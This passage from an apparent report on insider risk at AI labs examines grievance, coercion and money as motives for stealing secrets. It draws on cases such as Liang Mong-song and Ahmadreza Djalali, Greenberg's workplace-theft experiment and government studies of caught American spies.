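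The most striking evidence of a leak came from experts who had compared the companies' chips under electron microscopes for TSMC. They found that successive generations of Samsung's chips had grown more like TSMC's, with seven key parts of the process almost identical. This suggests that know-how had moved between the companies, but it doesn't show who carried it, since five of Liang's former colleagues had also gone to Samsung. The appeal judge, Sung-mei Hsiung, was also thinking about Taiwan's economy, and said of the country's few big corporations, "If we don't protect them, who are we supposed to protect".

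### The resignation letter at SMIC

Liang joined SMIC as co-chief executive in October 2017, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit*. On 15 December 2020 SMIC appointed Chiang, then 74, as vice-chairman, a post above Liang's. Chiang's earlier retirement had opened up the posts that Liang failed to get in 2006.

Liang offered to resign at the board meeting. He said that nobody had told him about the appointment beforehand and that he believed the company no longer respected or trusted him, according to CnTechPost (2020), which cited the Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper. SMIC's Shanghai shares fell by almost 10 per cent at one point the next day, according to Fortune (2020), which suggests that investors valued him highly. He later withdrew his resignation. He stayed on as co-chief executive but gave up his board seat, Verdict reports. He still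 held the job in 2026, when SMIC granted him more than 80,000 share units, according to 三立新聞網's *梁孟松低調神隱4年* (2026).

On both occasions Liang objected to how a company had treated him, and there is no sign that either objection was mainly about pay. The 2020 letter is better evidence of his feelings than his testimony, because he had no lawsuit to win when he wrote it. The letter may still have been partly a bargaining move, since he stayed.

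### How grievance differs from vanity

An engineer with a grievance, unlike one who is merely vain, believes that an employer has treated them unfairly. They can therefore think of selling the employer's secrets as collecting a debt, whereas someone who sells secrets to pay for a holiday would find it hard to see the sale as anything but theft.

The psychologist J. Stacy Adams, in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, gave the standard account of this in 1963. In his theory people compare what they get from a job (outcomes, O) with what they put in (inputs, I), and then compare that ratio with someone else's. They feel underpaid when

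O(self) / I(self) < O(other) / I(other)

Suppose two engineers at an AI company do equally good work, but one joined earlier and has $40 million in shares while the other has $4 million. If the share price doubles, the second engineer becomes $4 million richer, but the ratio stays at ten to one and the gap grows from $36 million to $72 million. Getting richer does not remove this kind of grievance, but a change of view might. If the second engineer accepts that the first took a bigger risk by joining an unproven company, and counts that risk as a contribution, the difference may seem fair.

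A person only has to believe he was treated unjustly to form a grievance. TSMC had a sensible reason for choosing Sun, and an engineer with a lower opinion of himself might have accepted it. Vanity can feed a grievance by raising what a person thinks he deserves, and Liang probably had some of both.

### Greenberg's experiment

The best-known test of whether unfair treatment leads to theft took place in factories. After losing two large contracts, a maker of small mechanical parts in the American Midwest cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, arranged for workers at the two plants to hear about the cut in different ways.

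At one plant, the company's president spoke to staff for about 90 minutes. He showed them charts of the lost income, apologised repeatedly, explained that everyone there would take the same cut, and spent an hour answering questions. At a second plant, a vice-president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, expressed no regret and said he had time for one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant, unaffected by the lost contracts, did not cut pay.

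Greenberg measured theft as the share of tools, supplies and other stock that went missing each week without a known cause such as waste or sales. The people who counted the stock did not know what he was testing. Before the cut, the three plants had similar theft rates.

| Plant | Stock missing during the ten weeks | Resignations in those weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
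| Pay cut, brief announcement | 8.9% | 12 |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 |

Theft rose at both plants where pay was cut, and fell again once normal pay returned. Compared with the plant that had no cut, theft rose by 5.2 percentage points where workers heard the brief announcement and by 2 points, about 60 per cent less, where they heard the full explanation. Workers at both plants had lost the same proportion of their pay, so financial need alone can't easily account for the difference. Perceived unfairness is a more likely explanation, because in questionnaires only the workers who had heard the brief announcement said they felt much more unfairly paid during the cut.

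The experiment has serious limits. Greenberg assigned the two explanations at random, but to only two plants, so an existing difference between them could have affected the result. The company chose which plant kept its pay. The explanations also differed in several ways, and the workers may have responded to the president's rank as much as to the charts. Missing stock cannot be traced to individuals, so nobody knows whether the workers who felt most cheated were the ones who stole.

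Other studies also link perceived unfairness to cheating and theft, though they differ on the details. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes an experiment in which people reported their own correct answers and received either 5 or 25 cents for each. When everyone knew about both rates, those on 5 cents cheated more, although they gained less by it. In *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, staff's views on the fairness of procedures helped to explain how much theft they saw, but their views on the fairness of pay did not. Retired garment workers interviewed in the 1980s had rarely stolen even when they felt badly treated, apparently because their union gave them a fair way to complain.

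Taking tools is also far less serious than giving a company's secrets to a foreign state, so Greenberg's percentages can't be used to estimate how many aggrieved engineers would spy. His results are more useful for thinking about motive, though he could not settle whether the workers stole to make up their lost pay or to make the company lose something, whether or not they gained. An engineer with $10 million would have little use for a buyer's cash to make up lost pay. But an engineer who wanted the old employer to lose something would not need to be paid, and might be drawn to the rival who could do it the most damage.

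### Disputes at AI companies

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable AI, in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said the personnel department then gave him a warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist. The official reason for his dismissal was a leak. According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him that it had fired him, rather than just warned him, because of the memo.

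OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. He then published a long essay arguing that American labs should protect their secrets much better against China, and later started an investment fund. He had a grievance against OpenAI, but his convictions gave him reason not to help China, the state most likely to want its secrets.

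Shunyu Yao, a physicist who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models for about a year, left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. (Another researcher with the same name in English worked at OpenAI and moved to the Chinese company Tencent.) In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-China statements", and objected to the company calling China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too. He wrote that the other 60 per cent involved internal information he could not share.

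Nobody accuses either man of spying. Yao kept Anthropic's confidences while criticising it in public, which suggests that an unhappy employee may still feel bound to protect an employer's secrets. His complaint also differs from Liang's. Yao said that Anthropic's public language had made it impossible for him to stay, and did not claim that the company had denied him a post or underpaid him. The percentages are his own and no one can check them, though he had little to gain by offending a former employer.

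Computing power is another likely source of grievance, because researchers cannot test large ideas without it and managers decide who gets it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its team for controlling advanced AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A researcher in that position may resent the broken promise more than the disagreement about safety. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

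Secrecy can create disputes over credit. The 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most large language models, listed its eight authors as equal contributors. An engineer who makes a comparable discovery today may have to keep it inside the company, where a manager can present it as the team's work and nobody outside can correct the record. People who aren't scientists can feel this grievance too. Ali Alzabarah complained in his private notes that others had taken credit for his work.

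Suspicion based on nationality may be the hardest of these grievances to remedy, because a researcher who loses a promotion can hope for the next one but can't change where she was born. If a lab moves her off a sensitive project without explanation, she may conclude that it was because of her nationality, even when it wasn't.

### Whether aggrieved staff can simply leave

AI researchers are in such demand that most of them could resign instead of taking revenge. Yao, Leike and Aschenbrenner all found new work or financial backing within months, and Liang found senior posts at two of TSMC's competitors. On this view, grievances in a well-paid, mobile workforce should lead to resignations and blog posts, and very rarely to espionage.

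The argument is good, but these examples overstate its strength, because people who resign and explain why are easier to find than people who stay and secretly take revenge. Resignations and theft can also rise together, as they did in Greenberg's factories. Almost a quarter of the workers who heard the brief announcement quit during the pay cut, and their plant had the most theft. Greenberg wondered whether workers with few other job options had stayed and stolen, or whether the angriest had stolen before they left. People in the technology industry have also stolen before leaving, as Anthony Levandowski did when he took files from Google on his way to founding a company.

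An employer can also lose a lot of money when an engineer resigns, even if no crime is committed. According to Chen, Samsung began mass-producing chips with a new type of transistor at least six months before TSMC could, and analysts expected TSMC to lose more than $1 billion of Apple's orders as a result. It is uncertain how much of that was due to Liang. A company that thought only about spies might be relieved to see an unhappy expert leave, and lose more from the departure than from most thefts.

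The law affects how easy it is to leave. American courts disagree about "inevitable disclosure", the doctrine that an employer can block a move to a job where the employee couldn't avoid using its secrets. In 2019 a federal court in Oregon counted 17 states that accepted the doctrine and five, including California, that rejected it, according to 呂. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to compete, so researchers in San Francisco can usually change labs at once. Taiwan's engineers have less freedom. A lawyer writing for SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, notes that courts there can restrict a former employee's work even after such an agreement has ended, though they often limit particular projects rather than the whole job. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a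 year while paying them.

Other people are stuck for practical reasons. Some depend on the job for a visa, or have too many unvested shares to give up. Other labs may not risk hiring someone who was dismissed for an alleged leak. A specialist in one company's in-house systems may have skills that no other employer needs, as Linwei Ding discovered when he looked for work in China. Researchers who want to train the largest models have few possible employers, and may have quarrelled with more than one. Contractors can leave easily but have nowhere much better to go.

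Mobility may therefore reduce the number of aggrieved staff but leave behind a group with fewer choices. Suppose 100 people at a lab feel badly wronged and 80 of them could easily find another job. If 70 of those 80 leave, the share of aggrieved staff who could not easily go rises from a fifth to two-thirds, or 20 of the remaining 30. Most of the 30 will do nothing worse than complain, but they would have the fewest other options to weigh against a stranger's offer of respect or of a laboratory abroad.

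Greenberg's results suggest that labs could take an inexpensive precaution by explaining why they chose one person for a promotion, or why a project lost its computing power, and by giving staff someone independent to appeal to. He warned that such explanations work only if people believe they are honest. Even a tactful explanation would probably not have satisfied Liang, who thought the decision itself was wrong. People with the fewest alternatives, such as raters who lose their contracts when their logins stop working, are also the least likely to get an explanation.

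## Coercion: Ahmadreza Djalali and pressure on researchers' families

Coercion threatens something a person already has, so it can be used on people who want nothing from a recruiter, unlike Liang Mong-song, who wanted recognition. Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, says that Iranian intelligence asked him to spy on European countries and that he refused. Iranian agents arrested him when he visited Iran in April 2016, and a court later sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. He has no known connection with AI, but like many AI researchers, he built a career in one country while keeping family and professional ties in another.

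### A scientist who says he refused

Djalali worked on disaster planning in Iran for ten years before moving to Stockholm for a doctorate. From 2012 he worked at a university in Italy, partly on EU-funded research into how health systems should prepare for terrorist attacks. He often returned to Iran to lecture and advise.

In *Why was I arrested by the Intelligence Ministry of Iran?*, a letter he wrote in prison in August 2017, Djalali describes being approached twice. In 2012 someone from a military centre asked him to stay in Iran and join a military university, and he declined. In 2014 two people, from a military centre and the intelligence ministry, asked him to gather information on European states' critical infrastructure, counter-terrorism plans and research projects. He says he told them that he was "just a scientist, not a spy" and that he helped Iranian universities out of love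 for his country. They asked him to forget the meeting and assured him he would have no trouble.

If this is true, Djalali was a patriot who was willing to teach in Iran without pay but refused to spy for it, and nobody threatened him until an appeal to his national loyalty had failed.

Iran's accusation is almost the reverse of his account. His interrogators said he had collected secret data on Iran's infrastructure and crisis planning and had passed it to Israel since 2008, and that Israel had arranged his studies and residence permits in return. Tehran's prosecutor later linked him to the killing of two Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran Human Rights' *Ahmadreza Djalali* (2025) quotes a recording leaked from prison in which he denies ever saying that he worked with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He once had a contract with Iran's defence ministry, but in a statement published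 by the Committee of Concerned Scientists he says he ended it in 2003 and had seen no classified data since 2002.

The publicly known evidence against Djalali is weak. It consists mainly of a letter supposedly from his wife, which his supporters call a forgery, and a confession he says his interrogators scripted. According to Amnesty International (2025), he said the interrogators had tortured him and threatened to kill or harm his family. A Revolutionary Court sentenced him on 21 October 2017 for "corruption on earth", a capital offence, and state television broadcast the confession that December.

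In *Opinion No. 92/2017 concerning Ahmadreza Djalali (Islamic Republic of Iran)* (2017), the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found that Iran had no legal basis for detaining Djalali and had seriously violated his right to a fair trial. Officials had arrested him without a warrant, held him for a week at an undisclosed place, taken nine months to charge him formally and rejected two lawyers he chose. The group asked Iran to release and compensate him. Iran did not respond, so the group relied on uncontested allegations. It did not decide whether he had spied for Israel or whether anyone had asked him to spy for Iran.

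Djalali's claim to have refused therefore rests on his own word, and he first made it public when he was facing execution. The timing also leaves some doubt, because he dates the refusal to 2014, but a body affiliated to Iran's armed forces invited him to give a speech in autumn 2015. Officials may have been waiting for a chance to punish him, or the people who arrested him may have had another reason.

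*Ten Years Held Hostage* (2026), published by the McCain Institute, which campaigns for Djalali's release, gives hostage diplomacy as a further explanation. In hostage diplomacy, a government jails people to extract concessions from other governments. Iran tried to trade Djalali for Asadollah Asadi, an Iranian diplomat jailed in Belgium, and for Hamid Nouri, a former official jailed in Sweden. European police arrested those two men in 2018 and 2019, so Iran cannot have arrested Djalali in 2016 to trade him for them, but it may still have wanted a prisoner it could trade later.

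In June 2024 Sweden exchanged Nouri for two other prisoners and left Djalali behind. He had a heart attack in 2025, then disappeared within the prison system for more than three months before guards returned him to Tehran's Evin Prison, according to The Brussels Times' *VUB professor held in Iran is still alive, says family*. In March 2026 Iran hanged another Swedish citizen, Kourosh Keyvani, the third man it had executed that year on charges of spying for Israel, according to Iran Human Rights' *Dual National Kourosh Keyvani Third Man Hanged for Israel Espionage in 2026*. Amnesty International Österreich's *Iran*, a petition updated in August 2026, describes Djalali as still imprisoned and in immediate danger of execution.

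### Silence, return or information

Transnational repression is a state's use of threats, surveillance or pressure on relatives to control people living abroad. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, count 126 new physical incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. They work for Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* attributes that year's incidents to 30 governments, with China, Vietnam and Russia the most active.

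These figures show that many governments can reach people abroad, but not how often they do so to obtain secrets. Freedom House's *NEW DATA* defines transnational repression as tactics that governments use "to stifle dissent" among exiles and diaspora communities. A scientist whom a government wants to use may not be a dissident, and a threat made by telephone is not a physical incident, so the count would miss almost any demand for technology. The wider research on transnational repression barely covers such demands either.

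In most documented cases, a government wants a person to stop speaking, come home or hand over information.

**Threats to relatives** can serve any of these aims. Gulchehra Hoja reports on China's treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, for Radio Free Asia in Washington. She has said that police in Xinjiang detained about two dozen of her relatives in early 2018, apparently to silence her. Yusufjan Amet, a Uyghur living in Turkey, said in 2019 that he had informed on other Uyghurs because the Chinese authorities were holding his mother. If so, the authorities wanted information about people rather than technology. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because the relatives are in Xinjiang, where independent reporters cannot work freely.

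**Travel bans** can trap people who go abroad to visit family. In June 2018 China stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving the country. China wanted their father, a former bank executive living abroad, for fraud. The siblings said the police had told them they were not suspects. China evidently wanted to make their father return. It let the siblings go home in 2021, although he is not known to have gone back.

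Governments can also use a ban to get information. In the United States, Muhammad Tanvir and two other Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on other Muslims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that they could sue the agents for damages, but it did not decide whether the allegation was true. An appeals court later found the agents immune.

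**Passports** give a government power over citizens living abroad, whom it cannot arrest. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so citizens had to go home for a new one. This puts pressure on exiles to return to a country where the police can question them about anything. It could also affect an engineer with no interest in politics, because an expired passport can make it difficult to renew a work visa.

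**Visas** matter most to people who want to visit a country, including scholars who study it and emigrants who have given up its citizenship. Since the 1990s, China has refused entry to Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature who had helped a leading dissident. Governments rarely explain such refusals, but this one punished Link for what he had said and done and warned other scholars to be careful about what they published. Its aim was closer to silencing critics than to getting information. A researcher hoping to see an elderly parent would have much more to lose from a refusal than Link did.

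Prosecution is the form of coercion most clearly linked to demands to spy. Aras Amiri, an Iranian who worked for the British Council in London, received a ten-year sentence in Iran. She said she had refused an invitation to spy for the intelligence ministry months before the sentence (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *Jailed British Council Employee Says She Rejected "Explicit Invitation" to Spy*, 2019). Iran's Supreme Court later acquitted her. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, a British-Australian scholar, wrote to Iranian officials from Evin Prison in 2019 to reject an offer to work for the intelligence branch of the Revolutionary Guards. British newspapers published her letters in January 2020.

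Moore-Gilbert's letters are the strongest evidence of the three. She had little reason to invent such an offer, because she was writing to the officials responsible for her case, who would have known if nobody had made one. Her case and Amiri's make Djalali's claim more believable, though they don't prove it. They also suggest that Iran sometimes wants a scholar's access to foreign institutions and uses a prison sentence to demand it.

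**Sexual blackmail** is usually a way to get information. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, was gay when sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1954 the KGB arranged a party, photographed him with other men and threatened to expose him. He spied for about seven years, first in Moscow and then at the Admiralty in London, until British police arrested him in 1962. Changes in law and attitudes have made this threat much weaker in many countries, though not for someone whose family or home government would still punish them. An affair or a private image could also be used for blackmail, but how well the threat works depends on how much the person fears exposure.

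### The FBI's request to Anming Hu

In April 2018, two FBI agents visited Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian nanotechnology expert, at his office at the University of Tennessee. One of them, Kujtim Sadiku, suspected Hu of belonging to a Chinese talent programme. Hu denied it, and Sadiku later testified that he had believed the denial, according to The Intercept's *Ridiculous Case* (2021).

Accounts differ on what Sadiku asked for next. Times Higher Education's *US fails in first Trump-era prosecution over China ties* reports that he admitted in court that the FBI had asked Hu to spy on China. *Trial Reveals Feds Falsely Accused Chinese-born US Professor of Espionage* (Reichman, 2021) reports that Sadiku conceded only that he had encouraged Hu to attend a symposium in China and had asked to meet him before and after the trip about "security concerns". Hu's lawyer called this a request to spy.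 Even the narrower request could have endangered Hu, since China can punish espionage with death. Hu emailed Sadiku to say that he was not going.

FBI agents then followed Hu for 21 months and watched his son, a first-year student at the university. Sadiku showed university officials a presentation linking Hu to the Chinese military, and admitted at trial that the link was false. The university dismissed Hu. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with six counts of fraud and making false statements. They accused him of hiding a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which by law could not fund work with China. The post paid him less than $2,000 a year, and he had disclosed it to the university more than once.

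In June 2021 the jury could not agree on a verdict. That September the judge acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports. The university later reinstated him.

The order of events suggests retaliation but doesn't establish it. Sadiku had begun looking into Hu before he asked for help, and nobody is reported to have told Hu that he would face charges if he refused. Pressure to find cases for the China Initiative could explain the prosecution just as well. The same caution applies to Djalali, whose arrest also followed a refusal. Unlike Djalali, Hu could choose his lawyer, question the agent in court and win an acquittal. But he still lost his job and spent well over a year under threat of prison. Other Chinese-born scientists could reasonably have concluded that it was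 risky either to help the FBI or to refuse.

### Pressure on AI researchers

In April 2025 the American consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which warned that China could pressure Chinese nationals at American AI labs through their relatives. The report draws on interviews with lab staff and security specialists, most of them unnamed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who wrote it, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that month that Chinese students in Berkeley had panicked during a power cut in 2019 because they could not make a compulsory check-in and feared that their families would suffer.

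This is second-hand testimony about students, with no names and no independent confirmation. It may be accurate, and people in that position would have good reason to stay anonymous. Even if every detail is right, reporting on oneself or one's classmates is different from stealing an employer's secrets. The story shows one way a government might keep control over citizens abroad, but it isn't evidence that an AI researcher gave up secrets under threat.

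The reported travel limits in China apply to AI experts who work there. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets there. If these reports are correct, China restricts its own experts mainly to keep knowledge in the country. They would also show that China considers AI researchers important enough to control, which makes pressure on researchers abroad more plausible. But holding employees' passports in China gives a company no similar power over engineers who live in the United States.

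Anthropic has told investors that state-backed actors might put pressure on its employees. Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered the risk realistic, not that anything has happened. In October 2025 The Times of London quoted security consultants who similarly warned that Chinese and Russian operatives were seducing technology workers in Silicon Valley, but the consultants were giving their impression of a trend rather than describing a documented theft.

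No public court case has established that a government obtained an AI company's secrets by threatening an employee or the employee's family. Amet says he cooperated under threat, but he informed on other exiles, not on an employer. The lack of AI cases is only moderate evidence that such coercion is rare. A researcher who gave in would have strong reasons to hide it, and one who refused might keep quiet to protect relatives. Threats also leave less evidence than bribes, because there is no payment to trace.

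### What a coerced agent is worth

A rough calculation shows how much the resentment that Burkett warns of might cost a service. Suppose a coerced agent has a one-in-four chance of confessing or breaking off contact in any three months, and a willing agent has a one-in-fifty chance:

| | Coerced agent | Willing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Still working after three months | 75% | 98% |
| Still working after three years | 3% | 78% |

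The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A service that uses threats loses about a quarter of its chance of success if it needs only one theft, and nearly all of it if it needs three years of work. Failed threats may also do the service little harm, because an official in the researcher's home country can make them by telephone or during a family visit, without risking arrest abroad.

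Coercion suits the theft of model weights better than the search for know-how. A service can check stolen weights by running the model, so a resentful engineer would find it hard to pass off a useless file as the real one. Know-how is easier to withhold, because a researcher forced to explain a training method could leave out a crucial step, and the recipients might lose months and a lot of computing power before they noticed. Getting know-how also usually requires willing conversation and many follow-up questions. Even with weights, a newer model may make the stolen one much less valuable within a year, and the service would then have to threaten the same person again or find somebody else.

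Vassall is a counterexample to Burkett's rule, because the KGB recruited him with threats and he spied for years. But the KGB also paid him, and he came to enjoy a flat and clothes that his salary could not cover. Once he had taken money and passed secrets, he was guilty of something far more serious than what the photographs showed. Coercion may have started his spying without being the main reason he continued.

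### Support for threatened staff

A company worried about coercion might keep anyone with relatives in certain countries away from its secrets. This could help protect those researchers, since a government has less reason to threaten someone who can't reach anything valuable. But it would restrict many people because of a threat that few of them may ever receive. It would also give threatened employees a strong reason to stay silent. An engineer who expects to lose her project, and perhaps her visa, for reporting a threatening call to her parents may fear the company as much as the caller.

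The caller benefits if a researcher tells nobody about a threat to her family. Her only choices are then to comply or to refuse alone, and each further demand is harder to report because she must explain why she did not report the first. A company that wants to hear about the first call has to make reporting safe. It could give staff a confidential contact outside their own management, pay for an independent lawyer and promise in advance that nobody will lose their job or pay for reporting. If she has to stop handling model weights for a while, she should be able to keep her rank and return to the work later.

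Some help has to come from governments, which control visas for relatives and can make diplomatic protests, but that help may be uneven. Berger (2026), in *Iran*, argues that Sweden has worked much harder for native-born citizens than for dual nationals such as Djalali, and that its quiet diplomacy has failed him. She is an advocate for prisoners like him, and nobody can know whether louder protests would have worked better. Still, an employee with two nationalities might reasonably doubt that either government would help her. Hu's experience gives Chinese-born scientists another reason to want their own lawyer present when they speak to the FBI.

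No employer can protect a parent in Tehran or Xinjiang, and a frightened employee may comply whatever the company offers. But the company can make sure that no employee, regardless of background, can copy the weights alone. If copying them requires approval from two other people and leaves a record, an engineer who is threatened can truthfully tell the person threatening her that she can't do it. He may not believe her, or may ask for something smaller, but he has less to gain from carrying out the threat.

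## What studies of caught spies say about motive

Klaus Fuchs, Peter Williams and Ahmadreza Djalali are well known partly because their cases are unusual. A single case can show how a motive works, but not how common it is, so researchers have collected larger samples, mostly of Americans who betrayed government secrets. These studies suggest that money has been the most common motive, often mixed with others, and that coercion is rare. But the studies cover only people the authorities identified, and few of them resembled an AI engineer made wealthy by shares.

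### The Defense Department's 209 spies

The US Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The centre has published four reports on American spies, covering 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017). Small Wars Journal, a website on military affairs, reposted Herbig's report in September 2025, so people in the field evidently still use it.

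All 209 spies were American citizens. Most had been convicted, but the list also includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. Researchers used press reports, books and other public sources to record every motive for each person, and marked one as the main motive. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime to explanations given after arrest, but for some spies they had only the later explanations. Herbig accepts that ranking the motives was subjective.

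Her categories differ slightly from MICE. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause before the United States, so it includes ideology. "Ingratiation" means trying to win the favour of a friend, lover or handler. "Recognition" means wanting one's talents to be noticed and rewarded, which is close to ego. In the table, the first number is how many people had each motive as their only or main one, and the number in brackets is how many had it at all.

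| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (41) | 47 (58) | 25 (37) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (17) | 13 (18) | 24 (30) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17) | 5 (22) | 10 (20) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (6) | 7 (12) | 7 (22) |
| Coercion | 5 (7) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Thrills | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 0 (5) |
| Recognition | 0 (2) | 1 (7) | 1 (18) |

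Money was the main motive for 63 per cent of spies who began in the 1980s but only 37 per cent of those who began later, for whom divided loyalties were almost as common a main motive. Recognition was the main motive for only one person in the latest group but played some part for 18, so a study that recorded one motive per spy would have missed its role in almost all of those cases.

Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, had several motives. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for a Chinese official, took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered him a share in a future consulting firm. Bergersen gave Kuo secret documents, believing they would go to Taiwan. Herbig lists his motives as money, then ingratiation and the recognition he expected from his new career. At his trial Bergersen denied doing it for money and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling.

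Volunteers made up 51 per cent of the earliest group, 64 per cent of the 1980s group and 59 per cent of the latest. Fuchs, Theodore Hall and Peter Williams all made the first move, which was fairly typical. Of the spies in the latest group who did not volunteer, foreign intelligence services recruited about three-fifths, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. A company that watched only for approaches by foreign officials would therefore miss many recruits.

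No one in the study who began spying after 1979 did so mainly because of coercion. Herbig says coercion declined because communist governments could no longer threaten Americans' relatives in Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell, and because growing acceptance of homosexuality made blackmail over it less effective. At least 31 of the 67 people in the latest group had relatives abroad, but none spied mainly because of threats. These findings offer some reassurance about American citizens, but they are weaker evidence about researchers on temporary visas, whom the study leaves out and whose governments may have more power over them.

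### Why the figures for money disagree

Published figures for the same spies can differ widely. Burkett, citing the 2008 report, says that 47 per cent of spies active in the first three decades claimed to have spied for money, as did 74 per cent of those active in the 1980s. The summary of the 2017 report gives 41 per cent for the first period, 45 per cent for the 1980s and 28 per cent since 1990.

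The 2017 summary counts motives rather than people. The 67 people in the latest group had 134 motives between them, and 37 of those, or 28 per cent, were money. As a share of the 67 people, that is 55 per cent. The older figures may count only people with a single motive. Among such people in the 2017 data, money was the motive for 45 per cent in the first period and 76 per cent in the 1980s, which is close to what Burkett reports, and for 32 per cent in the latest group. The share of recent spies motivated by money is therefore 28, 32, 37 or 55 per cent, depending on the method, but it has fallen since the 1980s by every method.

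Part of the fall reflects a change in who had secrets to sell. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, and many were junior servicemen hoping for quick cash. The authorities stopped 39 per cent of that group from passing anything on. Half of the latest group were 40 or older when they started, and 44 per cent had no current security clearance. Herbig also thinks that more people with foreign ties now hold sensitive jobs, and that better communications help them keep those ties.

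The definition of spying also widened. Herbig's latest group includes more people who leaked secrets to the public, broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents. Selling or giving national defence secrets to a foreign government accounted for 95 per cent of cases in the 1980s and 78 per cent afterwards. Leakers seldom expect payment, so including more of them lowers the share of spies motivated by money, even if the others are just as likely to spy for money as before.

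Naturalised citizens made up about a third of the latest group. Divided loyalties played some part for 17 of these 23 people, and for 13 of the 44 who were born American. These figures can't show how likely a naturalised citizen is to spy, because the study covers only people who spied, not the millions of naturalised citizens who never did. Herbig also found that foreign ties had become more common among the American-born spies, and warned against attributing the rise in divided loyalties only to immigrants.

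### What imprisoned spies told Project Slammer

Project Slammer was an American government study in which psychologists, federal agents and other specialists questioned spies in prison. They interviewed 45 convicted spies between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each, according to *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, a summary by MITRE, a non-profit that later analysed the data. They also spoke to 38 relatives, colleagues and other associates of 26 of the spies.

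According to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), the first subjects, all men and mostly volunteers, believed when they began spying that they were special, that they deserved better and that espionage harmed nobody. Their options had seemed to narrow until spying looked reasonable and they saw no easier way out. If that is right, a good alternative job might stop some people, such as an aggrieved AI engineer, from spying. But the men were describing how few options they felt they had, and someone with excellent prospects can still feel trapped.

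Almost all of the caught spies first thought of espionage after they had reached a position of trust, so checks at hiring could not have detected a plan. Some later considered confessing but did not know how to do it without severe punishment. The report gives no percentages, so it is unclear how many considered confessing.

The way the project chose its subjects limits what it can show. A planning document, the CIA's *Understanding Espionage*, required them to have been convicted and to have exhausted their appeals, which excluded anyone who had defected or was still contesting the verdict. The plan also offered immunity from further prosecution for the same offences. This removed one reason to lie, but subjects could still lie to make themselves look better. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer* (1988) reports that the team worried that year about journalists and other researchers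 seeking interviews with the same prisoners. A prisoner who has already told his story to a reporter may repeat the version that was well received.

MITRE reduced the interviews to 679 variables, on topics ranging from childhood to health. If a researcher compared 45 spies with other people on each variable separately, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 34 differences would look significant by chance. MITRE compared the spies with national averages, but people with security clearances have passed checks that most Americans have not. When it published the summary, MITRE still needed money to collect data on trusted employees for a fairer comparison.

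### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers focus less on a single motive than on how problems build up over time. In their model, a person first brings some predisposition to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts. Stress at home, at work or over money then makes it worse. The person starts to behave in worrying ways, and the employer ignores this or responds so clumsily that the danger grows. Each step raises the risk, but most people never go through all of them, and good management can stop someone from going further.

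In one case, a company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Years later he hacked the company, and he said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. His account fits Greenberg's finding that theft rose most after a curt explanation of a pay cut, though he had an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

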